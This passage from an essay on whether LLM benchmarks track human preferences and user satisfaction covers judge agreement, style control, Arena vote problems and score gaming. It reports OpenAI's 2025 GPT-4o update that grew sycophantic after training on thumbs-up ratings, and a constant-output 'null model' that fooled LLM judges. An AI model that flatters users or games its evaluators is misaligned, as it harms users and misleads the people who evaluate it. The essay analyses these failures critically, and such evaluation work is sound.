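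MT-Bench put about 82% of pairs in the same order as the votes did (a Kendall's tau of 0.64), even though its agreement with confidence was only 26.6%. The published percentages can't be averages over all 190 pairs, because MT-Bench separated only 22.6% of them and so couldn't have scored higher than that. They make sense if Li and colleagues divided by the roughly 163 pairs that the votes separated. In that case, MT-Bench agreed with the votes on practically every pair it separated, and its score is low because its confidence intervals are wide. Agreement with confidence is therefore largely another measure of separability, and more prompts would raise it even if the judge's preferences were no closer to people's.

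Li and colleagues' other measure, the pair-rank Brier score, applies the Brier score to predictions about pairs of models:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\{i,j\}}(\hat{p}_{ij}-o_{ij})^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs and $\hat{p}_{ij}$ is the bootstrap estimate of the probability that model $i$ scores lower than model $j$ on the benchmark. The outcome $o_{ij}$ is 1 if the votes rank $i$ below $j$ and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. Suppose one benchmark gives a 60% probability that $i$ ranks below $j$, and another gives 90%. If the votes agree with that order, the penalties are 0.16 and 0.01. If they don't, the penalties are 0.36 and 0.81. A benchmark that gave 50% for every pair would score 0.25.

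Arena-Hard-Auto scored 0.069, MT-Bench 0.09 and AlpacaEval 0.11, where lower is better. MT-Bench beat AlpacaEval even though its agreement with confidence was a third as high. AlpacaEval puts more pairs in the right order, but it also assigns high confidence to many of the pairs it gets wrong, while MT-Bench assigns low confidence to most of its mistakes. Confident mistakes matter more to a company that will act on whatever the benchmark shows, but a benchmark that rarely separates models is little help to a company choosing between two similar ones.

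### How much depends on the judge?

Li and colleagues repeated the test with other judges, using the same prompts.

| Judge | Spearman's rho with the votes | Agreement with confidence | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.705 | 65.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.770 | 66.7% | 83.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.932 | 90.9% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.952 | 84.8% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro combined | 0.965 | 91.5% | 89.5% |

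Separability was similar for all the judges, so it did not reveal that two of them ranked the models quite differently from the voters. A developer who switches to a cheaper judge should therefore validate the benchmark again. The combined result is probably a little too high, because it uses the two judges that had best matched the votes on the same 20 models.

Judges may also favour models from their own company. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, OpenAI's models ranked an average of 0.6 places higher than in people's votes, and Anthropic's ranked an average of 0.8 places lower. This is weak evidence because the comparison included only nine models.

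Raju, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge*, also found that agreement with people's votes depends on which model is the judge. They validated their own set of 1,573 prompts against the Arena, using ten models. Agreement with the votes was roughly 10% lower when Llama 3.1 405B replaced GPT-4o as the judge, and 20% lower with the 70B version.

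They also report a rho of only 0.187 between Arena-Hard-Auto and the votes, but this is almost certainly an error. Their other figures imply that the two rank at least 34 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order with confidence, and with that much agreement, rho can't fall below about 0.4.

All these judges are old by now. *Reliability without Validity*, the 2026 study of 21 judges, includes models released up to March 2026. On MT-Bench's human preferences, the judges picked the same answer as people in 79% to 85% of comparisons. The study also gives Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

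$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The judges' kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51, and the study concludes that raw agreement greatly overstates how good the judges are.

Chance explains only part of the gap between raw agreement and kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, with raw agreement of 84.9%. If two judges choosing at random between two answers agree half the time, 84.9% corresponds to a kappa of 0.70. The rest of the gap seems to come from comparisons that people called a tie, which kappa includes and the raw figure leaves out. Judges are evidently much better at picking the answer people prefer than at recognizing when people have no preference.

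Showing the answers in both orders is still worthwhile, because some judges favor one position. Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdicts, but it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, while an unbiased judge would have chosen it half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were within half a percentage point of an even split.

The difference in length between answers had almost no effect on the 21 judges' verdicts, with a correlation never above 0.011. That is surprisingly low, because longer answers are sometimes better, and a good judge should prefer them when they are. The study used only one set of instructions for the judges and warns against assuming that length bias has disappeared.

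### Style control

If voters and judges like long, neatly formatted answers, a model can gain votes without knowing more. Style control tries to remove this effect by adding the differences in style between two answers to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_f \gamma_f z_f)}}$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' strengths, $z_f$ is the difference between the answers in style feature $f$, and $\gamma_f$ is the effect of that feature on the verdict. Li and colleagues used four features: answer length and the densities of headings, bold text and lists. They divided the difference in length by the answers' combined length, so answers of 600 and 400 words differ by 200/1,000, or 0.2, before rescaling. Ranking the models by $\beta$ estimates how they would compare if all their answers had the same style.

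Arena-Hard-Auto's best-known figure is a 98.6% correlation with human preferences. That comparison used only votes on hard English prompts and applied style control to both the benchmark and the votes. The table shows how the result changed with the choice of votes.

| Arena-Hard-Auto scores | Votes used as the criterion | Spearman's rho | Agreement with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | All English prompts | 0.932 | 90.9% |
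| Ordinary | Hard English prompts | 0.967 | 98.6% |
| Ordinary | Hard English prompts, style-controlled | 0.949 | 94.4% |
| Style-controlled | Hard English prompts, style-controlled | 0.986 | 98.6% |

Moving from all English prompts to hard ones raised rho by 0.035, and controlling for style on both sides added another 0.019. Comparing a benchmark of hard prompts with votes on hard prompts is reasonable, but the result then applies only to people who ask hard questions.

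Style control also removed the advantage of padded answers. Li and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, as well as Llama 3.1 70B, to answer in more detail. This raised the scores of Gemini and GPT-3.5 by 1.4 and 2.5 points without style control, but with it their detailed versions scored about 4 points lower than the normal ones.

Style control can overcorrect. When Li and colleagues told Llama to use as much formatting as possible, its score without style control barely changed, from 44.5 to 44.9. With style control, the normal version scored 41.7 and the heavily formatted one 34.9. The formula estimates one average effect of formatting across all models, so it can lower a model's score for formatting that hadn't raised it.

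It is also unclear whether style control brings a ranking closer to what the models can do. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) tested this on 137,293 French votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Answers with more bold text and a more varied vocabulary won more often. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 11% higher odds of winning, which would raise an even chance to about 53%. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. Turning on the live leaderboard's own version of style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first.

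The adjusted rankings agreed no better with capability benchmarks than the raw ranking did, even though many people would find it more plausible to see GPT-5.3 at the top. For 38 models, rho with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability, was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.635 after adjusting for everything. The first two figures are too close to tell apart. Better models may organize their answers more clearly, in which case removing the credit for this would discard useful information. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings. To separate bias from quality, researchers would have to show people the same content with and without the formatting.

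### Prompts and votes from the same place

Arena visitors both wrote the prompts in Arena-Hard-Auto and cast the votes that Li and colleagues used to validate it, so the validation is circular. The high agreement shows that the benchmark can predict the Arena's ranking, but other people may ask different questions and prefer different answers. Chiang and colleagues expect the Arena's voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, and warn that prompts from a chat website may not represent professional uses.

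But taking prompts from the Arena doesn't guarantee high agreement. Li and colleagues drew two random sets of 500 Arena prompts and ran a simplified test in which the judge saw each pair of answers only once. Rho with the votes was 0.65 and 0.73 for the random sets and 0.95 for Arena-Hard-Auto. Selecting hard, specific prompts made a large difference.

The WildChat test answers part of the objection, because its prompts come from outside the Arena. The selected prompts had a rho of 0.915 with the Arena votes and 88.6% agreement with confidence, compared with 0.455 and 36.4% for random prompts. The selection method therefore works on prompts from another source, but this test still uses Arena votes as the standard for comparison.

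A stronger test would use different voters too. Zilinskas and colleagues compared Compar:IA's raw ranking with the Arena's for 49 models and found a rho of 0.79, lower than the 0.93 between Arena-Hard-Auto and the Arena in 2024. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different models and years. Still, a benchmark may match one group of voters more closely than another group does.

### Who votes?

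The best evidence on how preferences differ between groups comes from *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), a study by Prolific, a company that recruits people for surveys. In the study, 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models in conversations of at least three turns. A model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Some of this difference is noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, but age seems to matter most.

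Mistral's Magistral Medium model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons in that age group. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. If most of the Arena's voters are young, its ranking could be a poor guide for a company with older customers. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) also found that groups within the Arena's data disagreed substantially, and that some preferred opposite models in the same pair.

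There may also be less evidence than the number of votes suggests. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the Arena data it uses don't identify voters, so one person may have cast many of the votes. Compar:IA's public data don't identify voters either. If people with unusual tastes vote often, confidence intervals that treat every vote as independent will be too narrow, as they are for benchmarks with many variants of the same question.

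Voters' standards also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes between models that stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. The same voters became harsher over time, so the rise wasn't only due to new people joining. But when voters chose a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often at the end as at the start. Rankings based on choices between answers are therefore fairly safe from this drift. Anyone who uses the votes to estimate how many answers are acceptable should compare only votes from the same period, or adjust for the drift using models that haven't changed.

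### Two votes out of 57,477

First place can depend on very few votes, even without manipulation. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two changed the leader from one version of GPT-4 Turbo to another.

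In both votes, the runner-up had lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd in one vote and 45th in the other. Such upsets strongly affect Bradley-Terry ratings, because each vote counts in proportion to how far the result was from the prediction. A model with a 400-point lead is expected to win 10 times out of 11. Each win raises its rating in proportion to 1/11, and each loss lowers it in proportion to 10/11, so one loss cancels ten wins.

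In MT-Bench's set of expert votes, changing the top-ranked model required removing 92 of the 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert voters and carefully written questions made the ranking harder to change. Another possible reason is that the set has only six models, which makes a near tie for first place less likely.

Huang and colleagues searched for the most influential votes, and removing two random votes would almost never have such an effect. Their result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied. When developers validate a benchmark against the Arena, whether it ranks two such models in the same order is therefore weak evidence of how good the benchmark is.

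### Liked answers and correct answers

Chiang and colleagues checked the quality of the votes by having graduate students judge a sample of the same comparisons. The students didn't know which model had written which answer, and they spent three to five minutes on each comparison, checking facts with a search engine. They agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap between these rates to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

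Even the 73% agreement is only about what chance would give. It comes from contests between GPT-4 Turbo and the much weaker Llama 2 13B, in which the voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo 81% of the time and the first student preferred it 89% of the time. Ignoring ties, two people who chose at random with those frequencies would agree about 75% of the time (0.81 × 0.89 + 0.19 × 0.11, with rounding). Agreement in the other comparisons was better than chance, and the best was 83%, where chance would give about 71%. Both the voters and the students clearly thought GPT-4 Turbo was the better model, but a single vote was a poor predictor of which answer a careful reader would choose.

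People can also only vote on what they notice. In Petrova and colleagues' study, people called a tie in 10% of overall comparisons, but in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety. Most conversations probably gave them no reason to judge these qualities. A model could therefore win most of its votes and still be less safe than its rivals.

In the study of 21 judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B matched human preferences on MT-Bench almost equally well (85% and 84%), but on JudgeBench Claude picked the correct answer 96% of the time and Llama only 66%. A developer who had checked both judges only against people's preferences would have had little reason to choose Claude.

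A vote records which of two answers a person liked better. That may be close to the right measure for a company that wants people to enjoy using its chatbot. It is much worse for medical or legal advice, where people often ask because they don't know the answer. A clear, friendly answer that confidently gives the wrong dose of a medicine can still win the vote, and a benchmark that agrees perfectly with the voters will score it higher too.

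## Do its scores track how satisfied users say they are?

A satisfaction rating, unlike a vote between two answers, comes from someone who has used a model or service for their own purposes. It therefore also reflects things like speed, the interface and whether the answers turned out useful.

*A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2024) compared a benchmark's scores with users' satisfaction ratings. The benchmark, User Reported Scenarios, consists of questions that people had asked chatbots. In February 2024, 712 participants from 23 countries submitted recent conversations, in English or Chinese, and said what they had wanted from each. Removing duplicates and poor entries left 1,846 cases.

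Participants chose from six intents: factual questions, professional problems, help with text, advice, creative ideas and leisure. One person asked how long 13.72 GB takes to transfer at 10 MB per second, and another asked for an English name for a cat. The categories are based on an earlier survey of 411 people, in which Wang, Ma and colleagues tested a list of seven intents (*Understanding User Experience in Large Language Model Interactions*, 2024).

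Ten services then answered 1,024 of the cases, and GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 10. The grading prompt contained the question, the user's intent, a reference answer and an instruction to treat the reference as worth 8. GPT-4 had also written the references, which the researchers had checked. For each intent, GPT-4 applied five criteria before giving an overall grade. One is always "User Satisfaction", which is only GPT-4's judgment of whether the answer meets the user's needs.

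GPT-4o scored highest, at 8.15, and DeepSeek-chat lowest, at 6.29. To check for favouritism, Wang and colleagues regraded GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus on 200 cases. GPT-4o stayed ahead when Qwen wrote the references and did the grading, but the two scored about the same when Claude wrote the references. The size of GPT-4o's lead therefore depends partly on which model writes the references.

### What the 0.95 compares

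In the same survey, 420 people rated their satisfaction with chatbots for each intent from 1 to 5. The average ratings correlated at 0.95 with the benchmark's average scores. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the benchmark agrees with people's real experience.

The correlation is based on only six data points, one for each intent, and the benchmark score for each intent is an average over all ten services. If GPT-4o and DeepSeek-chat swapped all their scores, those averages wouldn't change and the correlation would still be 0.95, even though the best service would become the worst. The correlation is therefore not evidence that the benchmark ranks services by how satisfied users are with them.

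The correlation does show that GPT-4 and the users agree on which kinds of request chatbots handled less well. The services' average benchmark scores were between 7.2 and 7.5 for factual questions, professional problems and text tasks, and between 6.5 and 6.9 for advice, creative ideas and leisure. Users were also less satisfied with the last three. This difference between the two groups could produce most of the correlation. If users had given the first three kinds of request one rating and the last three a lower one, the correlation with the benchmark's averages would still be 0.89.

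With six data points, Fisher's formula gives a 95% confidence interval for the correlation of about 0.60 to 0.99. Even this range depends on the six intents being a random sample of what people do with chatbots, but the researchers chose them.

The survey and the benchmark also cover different mixes of services. About 82% of the conversations that participants reported were with ChatGPT, while the benchmark's averages give all ten services equal weight. GPT-4o wasn't released until May 2024, so nobody in the February survey could have rated it. The agreement may mean that chatbots of the time shared the same weaknesses, which helps in deciding what to improve but not in choosing between them.

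### Four hundred comparisons

The study's second check does compare services. Wang and colleagues picked 400 questions and showed five annotators two services' answers to each, without naming the services. The annotators couldn't decide in 50 cases. Bradley-Terry ratings from the other 350 correlated at 0.94 with the benchmark scores. With ten services, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation is about 0.76 to 0.99.

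This is reasonable evidence that the benchmark can distinguish strong services from weak ones. But the evidence is about preference votes, and the five annotators who voted were judging answers to other people's questions. Someone who had asked for travel advice, for example, might have cared about a detail that an annotator would ignore.

The agreement is also weak evidence about the middle of the table. Five services, from Claude 3 Opus down to ERNIE-Bot-4, scored between 7.31 and 7.50. The expected correlation among those five is only about 0.4, according to the formula for range restriction. There are too few votes to rank these services much more reliably. Each service appears in about 70 usable comparisons, so its win rate is uncertain by roughly 12 percentage points in either direction.

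The overall ranking also depends on the language mix. More than half of the collected cases were in English, but the published averages imply that about four fifths of the graded cases were in Chinese. On advice, creative ideas and leisure, ERNIE-Bot-4 came second in Chinese and near the bottom in English. The English result is based on fewer than 50 questions, so it may be due to chance, but an English speaker would still be unwise to rely on the combined ranking.

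### When users rate each service

To check whether a benchmark ranks services by how satisfied users are with them, researchers need satisfaction ratings for each service. For *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), Awan, Munaf and Noor surveyed 388 people in late 2025. The ratings below come from the 237 who answered the second version of the questionnaire, many of whom rated several services.

| Service | Number of ratings | Average satisfaction (1 to 5) | 95% interval |
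|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 45 | 3.80 | 3.50 to 4.10 |
| ChatGPT | 139 | 3.78 | 3.60 to 3.97 |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 3.78 | 3.51 to 4.04 |
| Gemini | 88 | 3.51 | 3.31 to 3.71 |
| Grok | 26 | 3.50 | 3.14 to 3.86 |
| Mistral | 19 | 3.32 | 2.72 to 3.92 |
| Llama | 21 | 2.95 | 2.39 to 3.52 |

Awan and colleagues suggest that once models are good enough, small benchmark gains matter less to users than things like interface and price. That may be right, but the tie between Claude and ChatGPT at the top is weak evidence for it. If the ratings are independent, the 95% interval for the difference between Claude and ChatGPT runs from about −0.33 to 0.37, so a real difference as large as the one between ChatGPT and Gemini (0.27) would fit the data. Detecting a 0.2-point difference 80% of the time would take about 400 ratings per service.

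The noise also limits how well any benchmark could agree with these ratings. By the method from the section on correlations, the reliability of the seven averages is about 0.6, so the expected correlation is only about 0.77 even for a perfect benchmark. Most of that reliability comes from Llama's low rating. Without Llama, the reliability drops to about 0.2 and the expected correlation to about 0.46. These estimates are rough because they rest on so few services, but they suggest that a correlation of 0.4 with this survey would not be good evidence of a flaw in the benchmark.

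Awan and colleagues leave the correlation between satisfaction ratings and benchmark scores to future work. They acknowledge that a five-point scale can hide differences, because most people who keep using a service are at least fairly happy with it.

The survey's respondents aren't typical users either. Awan and colleagues recruited them mainly through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks. About 80% used AI chatbots daily, and the largest group were software developers. Developers rated Claude 4.07 on average and ChatGPT 3.73, but only 14 of them rated Claude.

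### Interface and habit

Users rate the whole service, while most benchmarks test only the model. When ChatGPT users rated the importance of their reasons for adopting it, they gave the interface 4.06 out of 5 and the quality of the answers 3.55. Even a benchmark that measured answer quality perfectly could miss the interface, which these users rated as more important.

Feedback on Cursor, an AI coding tool with a choice of models from several companies, shows a similar pattern. *Developer Experiences with Cursor AI-native IDE* (2026) sorted developers' comments by theme. Usability and access, which includes setup, controls and accounts, made up 27.4% of the feedback, compared with 11.3% for the choice of models and their abilities.

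Habit may matter even more. People whose first AI chatbot was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 on average, while those who started with another rated it 2.82. That 1.34-point gap is larger than the gap between the best and worst services in the table. About 72% of ChatGPT's raters had started with it. If only half had, and each group's average stayed the same, ChatGPT's overall average would have been 3.49, just below Gemini's, without any change to the model.

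Awan and colleagues think people may get used to their first chatbot and judge others against it. People who try several chatbots may also be harder to please. Dissatisfied users leave, which raises the average rating among those who remain. In each case, a chatbot's rating depends on who is using it as well as on how good it is.

Users' ratings for particular tasks are a better check on a benchmark than their overall satisfaction. On technical and analytical work, Claude's users gave it 4.00 and Gemini's users gave it 3.19, a much wider gap than in overall satisfaction. Developers of a coding benchmark would do better to compare its scores with these ratings, although the ratings have the same problems of sampling and habit.

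### What users say and the number they give

Assigning models to people at random avoids most of the problems with habit. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person talked for about ten minutes with one of six models, using an interface that was the same for every model and hid its name. An AI interviewer based on GPT-4o then asked them for their opinion of the chatbot and a rating out of 5.

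Liu and colleagues kept 1,206 sessions. A language model read what people had told the interviewer and scored their general opinion as 1 (bad), 2 (mediocre) or 3 (good).

| Model | Rating people gave (1 to 5) | General opinion in their own words (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.71 | 1.80 |
| GPT-4o | 4.69 | 2.05 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.64 | 2.02 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.58 | 1.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.56 | 2.10 |
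| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.38 | 2.06 |
| All six | 4.58 | 1.97 |

People gave nearly perfect ratings to chatbots they had just described as mediocre. Across individual sessions, the ratings correlated only weakly with the opinions. The models' order also differs between the two columns (Spearman's rho = −0.54). Six models are far too few to show that the two measures are negatively correlated in general. But a benchmark whose scores closely matched the first column could not also match the second, so its developers could report success or failure depending on which column they chose.

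Liu and colleagues trust the interviews more than the ratings, because people differ in how generously they rate and may give ratings little thought. But the automatic scoring of the interviews added some noise, as its score for general opinion correlated at 0.77 with the scores human annotators gave the same answers. A short, neutral reply such as "it was fine" may also come from someone who got exactly what they wanted. The interviewer's more specific questions may be more useful to developers. For example, on the same three-point scale, people rated the models 2.60 for understanding their requests but only 2.29 for meeting their needs.

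Even under these conditions, the rating reflected more than the quality of the answers. DeepSeek-R1 displayed its reasoning before each answer, which some people enjoyed and others wanted to be able to turn off. It had the lowest rating of the six models, by a margin too large to be chance. A benchmark that graded only the final answers would not have measured how people reacted to the displayed reasoning.

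Llama came first here but last in the survey by Awan and colleagues. The Llama versions may differ, and only 21 people rated it in the survey. They mostly used Llama through other companies' websites and apps, which Awan and colleagues think made it harder to use. That disadvantage disappears when every model has the same interface.

A convincing test of a benchmark would combine the strengths of these studies. Researchers could randomly assign each person a model, hide its name, let them use it for their own work for a few weeks, and then ask how satisfied they were with it on each kind of task. With 20 models and 400 people per model, this would need 8,000 participants, which is expensive for a university but not for a company with millions of users.

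### Watching what users do

Companies can also infer satisfaction from behaviour. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes how Cursor does this. Cursor tracks the share of AI-written code that is still in the user's project after fixed periods, and has a language model read each user's next message. Someone who moves on to the next feature is probably satisfied, and someone who pastes in an error message probably isn't. Everything in this part is the company's own account, and outsiders can't check most of it.

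These signals don't require people to answer a survey, and politeness is less likely to inflate them. But they can still mislead. A developer may keep bad code because nobody has noticed the bug, or move on after giving up on the tool and fixing the problem by hand.

User satisfaction also depends on which tasks a model gets. *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task* (O'Keefe and Volkov) describes a program that predicts whether a user will be satisfied with a response. Users reacted well to 96% of the responses rated most likely to succeed and 71% of those rated least likely. Suppose two equally good models handle only requests from these two groups, easy and hard. If 80% of the first model's requests are easy and 20% of the second's are, users will seem satisfied with 91% of the first model's responses and 76% of the second's. Cursor avoids this problem in its final tests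 by running the alternatives side by side on live traffic.

Cursor also has its own benchmark, CursorBench, whose results it compares with these signals. According to *Working at the frontier*, an Anthropic marketing piece about its customer Cursor, Cursor built the benchmark because public scores had stopped matching developers' reactions to new models. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, gives the example of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5, which score 73.3% and 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified but are much further apart on a broader set of tasks.

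According to the report, this is because public benchmarks contain mostly narrow, carefully described problems, some of which models have seen in training. CursorBench uses tasks from the Cursor team's own coding sessions. Its median task description has 390 characters, versus 1,185 to 3,055 on the public benchmarks compared. Its median solution changes 181 lines of code, versus 7 to 10 on two versions of SWE-bench. In one task, the user complains in a couple of lines that a process reports failure even though its later attempts succeeded. The model has to find the cause in the code and in logs full of irrelevant warnings.

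In March 2026, Cursor published a chart comparing benchmark rankings with its measures of user behaviour. Heloir Yan (2026) says in *Five Charts Cursor Didn't Explain* that CursorBench matched those measures more closely than public benchmarks did. Arena-Hard-Auto and User Reported Scenarios also came with comparisons against outside judgments, so the article's claim that no public benchmark offers this kind of evidence goes too far. But comparisons with what people do in their daily work are rarer and more relevant to a company choosing a coding model.

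Heloir Yan gives no correlation or number of models, so it is hard to tell how strong the agreement is. The tasks come from Cursor's own engineers, who may work differently from its customers. Cursor also uses the benchmark to compare its own models with competitors' models, so it has an interest in the result. Since the chart appeared, the benchmark has changed to version 4.1, with longer tasks than in March, so the agreement would need checking again.

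A correctness score also leaves out some of what users care about, such as cost. On Cursor's current leaderboard, Grok 4.7 at its extra-high setting scores 48.6% and Claude Haiku 5.5 at its maximum setting scores 48.4%, and Cursor warns that such small differences may not be meaningful. But the average task costs $10.19 with Grok and $1.14 with Haiku.

### Satisfied users can be worse off

All these measures assume that satisfied users got what they needed. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Becker and colleagues in which 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in large software projects. The developers estimated that using Cursor had made them 20% more productive, but tasks took them 19% longer with it.

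The experiment was small, and coding tools have improved a great deal since. It is still a reason to be cautious about surveys, because professionals judging their own work got even the direction of the effect wrong. If they had rated the tool by how much time they thought it saved, a benchmark that agreed with their ratings would have given it a high score even though it slowed them down.

The best-known case of user satisfaction misleading a developer is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model much more sycophantic, meaning that it gave users pleasing answers even when those answers were bad for them. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

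Before the release, OpenAI had run its usual benchmarks, and the results generally looked good. It had also given the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These users seemed to like the update, so OpenAI released it even though some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI later said this was the wrong decision.

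The benchmark scores and user ratings agreed, but neither showed that the model was sycophantic. None of the benchmarks that OpenAI used to approve releases tested for sycophancy, and people tend to like being agreed with. OpenAI had also started training the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks probably made the sycophancy worse. The ratings were then a poor way to check the model, because it had been trained to get good ones.

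An average can also hide harm to a minority. If an update raises the satisfaction of 95% of users by 0.1 points and lowers that of the other 5% by a full point, the average still goes up. When a model is sycophantic, even the users it harms may give it a thumbs-up at the time, since someone about to make a rash decision may be grateful for the encouragement.

OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before releases and will hold back a model over problems with its behaviour, even if users like the model. Benchmark developers can take a similar precaution by comparing their scores with a measure of success as well as with satisfaction. For a coding benchmark, that measure could be the time people need to finish a task or the number of bugs that turn up in the following month. The benchmark should not reward a model for pleasing its users if it scores badly on success.

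## Does a validated benchmark stay valid once it is used?

A validated benchmark may not stay valid for later models, because the validation study covers only the models tested in it. Developers may tune later models for the score, which can make it a poor check, as happened with thumbs-up ratings once OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to earn them. Developers may also train models on text that includes the test questions. Or later models may all do so well that the benchmark can't tell them apart.

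### A constant answer that beat real models

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested how far a score can diverge from quality. They entered a "null model", a program that returns the same text for every prompt, in three chat benchmarks that use LLM judges. The text contained no useful information, so no person would prefer it to a real answer.

| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified result for a real model, October 2024 |
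|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, adjusted for length) | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

In validation, Arena-Hard-Auto's ranking of 20 models agreed closely with the ranking from people's votes, with a Spearman's rho of 0.932. But nobody had built any of those models to fool the judge, and high agreement on ordinary models doesn't show that a benchmark can resist gaming. Adding the null model as a 21st, ranked first by the benchmark and last by people, would have lowered rho to about 0.67.

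Keeping the prompts secret would not have helped, because Zheng and colleagues prepared their text without using the benchmarks' prompts. AlpacaEval's correction for length raised the null model's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5% because the text was short.

The judge was a November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and newer judges may be harder to fool. Developers can test this by including some worthless answers in the validation. They should also read a sample of answers from any model that does surprisingly well. Doing so would have exposed the null model at once, though Zheng and colleagues warn that someone could write cheating answers that are harder to spot.

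### Testing many versions and publishing one

A more common way to improve a score is to test several versions of a model and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Meta tested 27 private versions on the Arena shortly before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. Google tested 10 in the first three months of that year.

This inflates the published rating even if the versions are all equally good, because the highest rating probably belongs to a version that got lucky. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard error $SE$, the expected rating of the best of $N$ equal versions is

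$$E[\text{best}] = R + c_N \cdot SE$$

where $R$ is their true rating and $c_N$ is about 1.5 for 10 versions and 2.0 for 27. With a standard error of 11 points, picking the best of 27 would add about 22 points.

The researchers, many of them from the AI company Cohere, tried this by submitting one of Cohere's models twice under different names. The two copies got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes only the higher rating still benefits from the noise.

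The two sides disagree about how large the benefit is. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a simulation in which testing 10 versions adds about 100 points, but elsewhere it gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions. Testing more versions can't reduce the gain, so the two figures can't both describe the same simulation. LMArena objects that the result depends on how much the simulated models vary, which the researchers chose. LMArena's own estimate is a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise a model's chance of winning a vote from 50% to 51.6%. It adds that the bias disappears as new votes come in.

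LMArena's estimate seems reasonable if it only has to account for luck, but a company's versions usually differ. When the researchers submitted two versions of a larger Cohere model, they were rated 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. If voters really prefer one version, new votes won't remove its lead.

### Llama 4 and the damage to the criterion

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick shows how large such a lead can be. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that an "experimental" version reached second place on the Arena in April 2025, while the standard downloadable version later ranked 32nd. The experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized this version to suit people's preferences.

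With style control, the experimental version fell only to fifth place, so most of its advantage over the standard version probably came from something other than length and formatting. The drop to 32nd makes the difference look larger than it was, because many models had similar ratings.

Meta denied training Llama 4 on test sets. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. The team had used different models for different benchmarks.

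Practices like these also make the Arena less useful for validating other benchmarks. Arena voters and LLM judges often give high ratings to the same kinds of answers, such as long, cheerful ones. If a developer trains a model to write such answers, the model will rise in both the Arena ranking and the LLM-judged ranking, and the correlation between them will stay high. The correlation could even increase while both rankings become worse measures of ability, so repeating the validation against the same votes wouldn't reveal the problem.

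*The Leaderboard Illusion* tests how much a developer can gain from Arena data. The researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same amount of data, but varied the share that came from the Arena.

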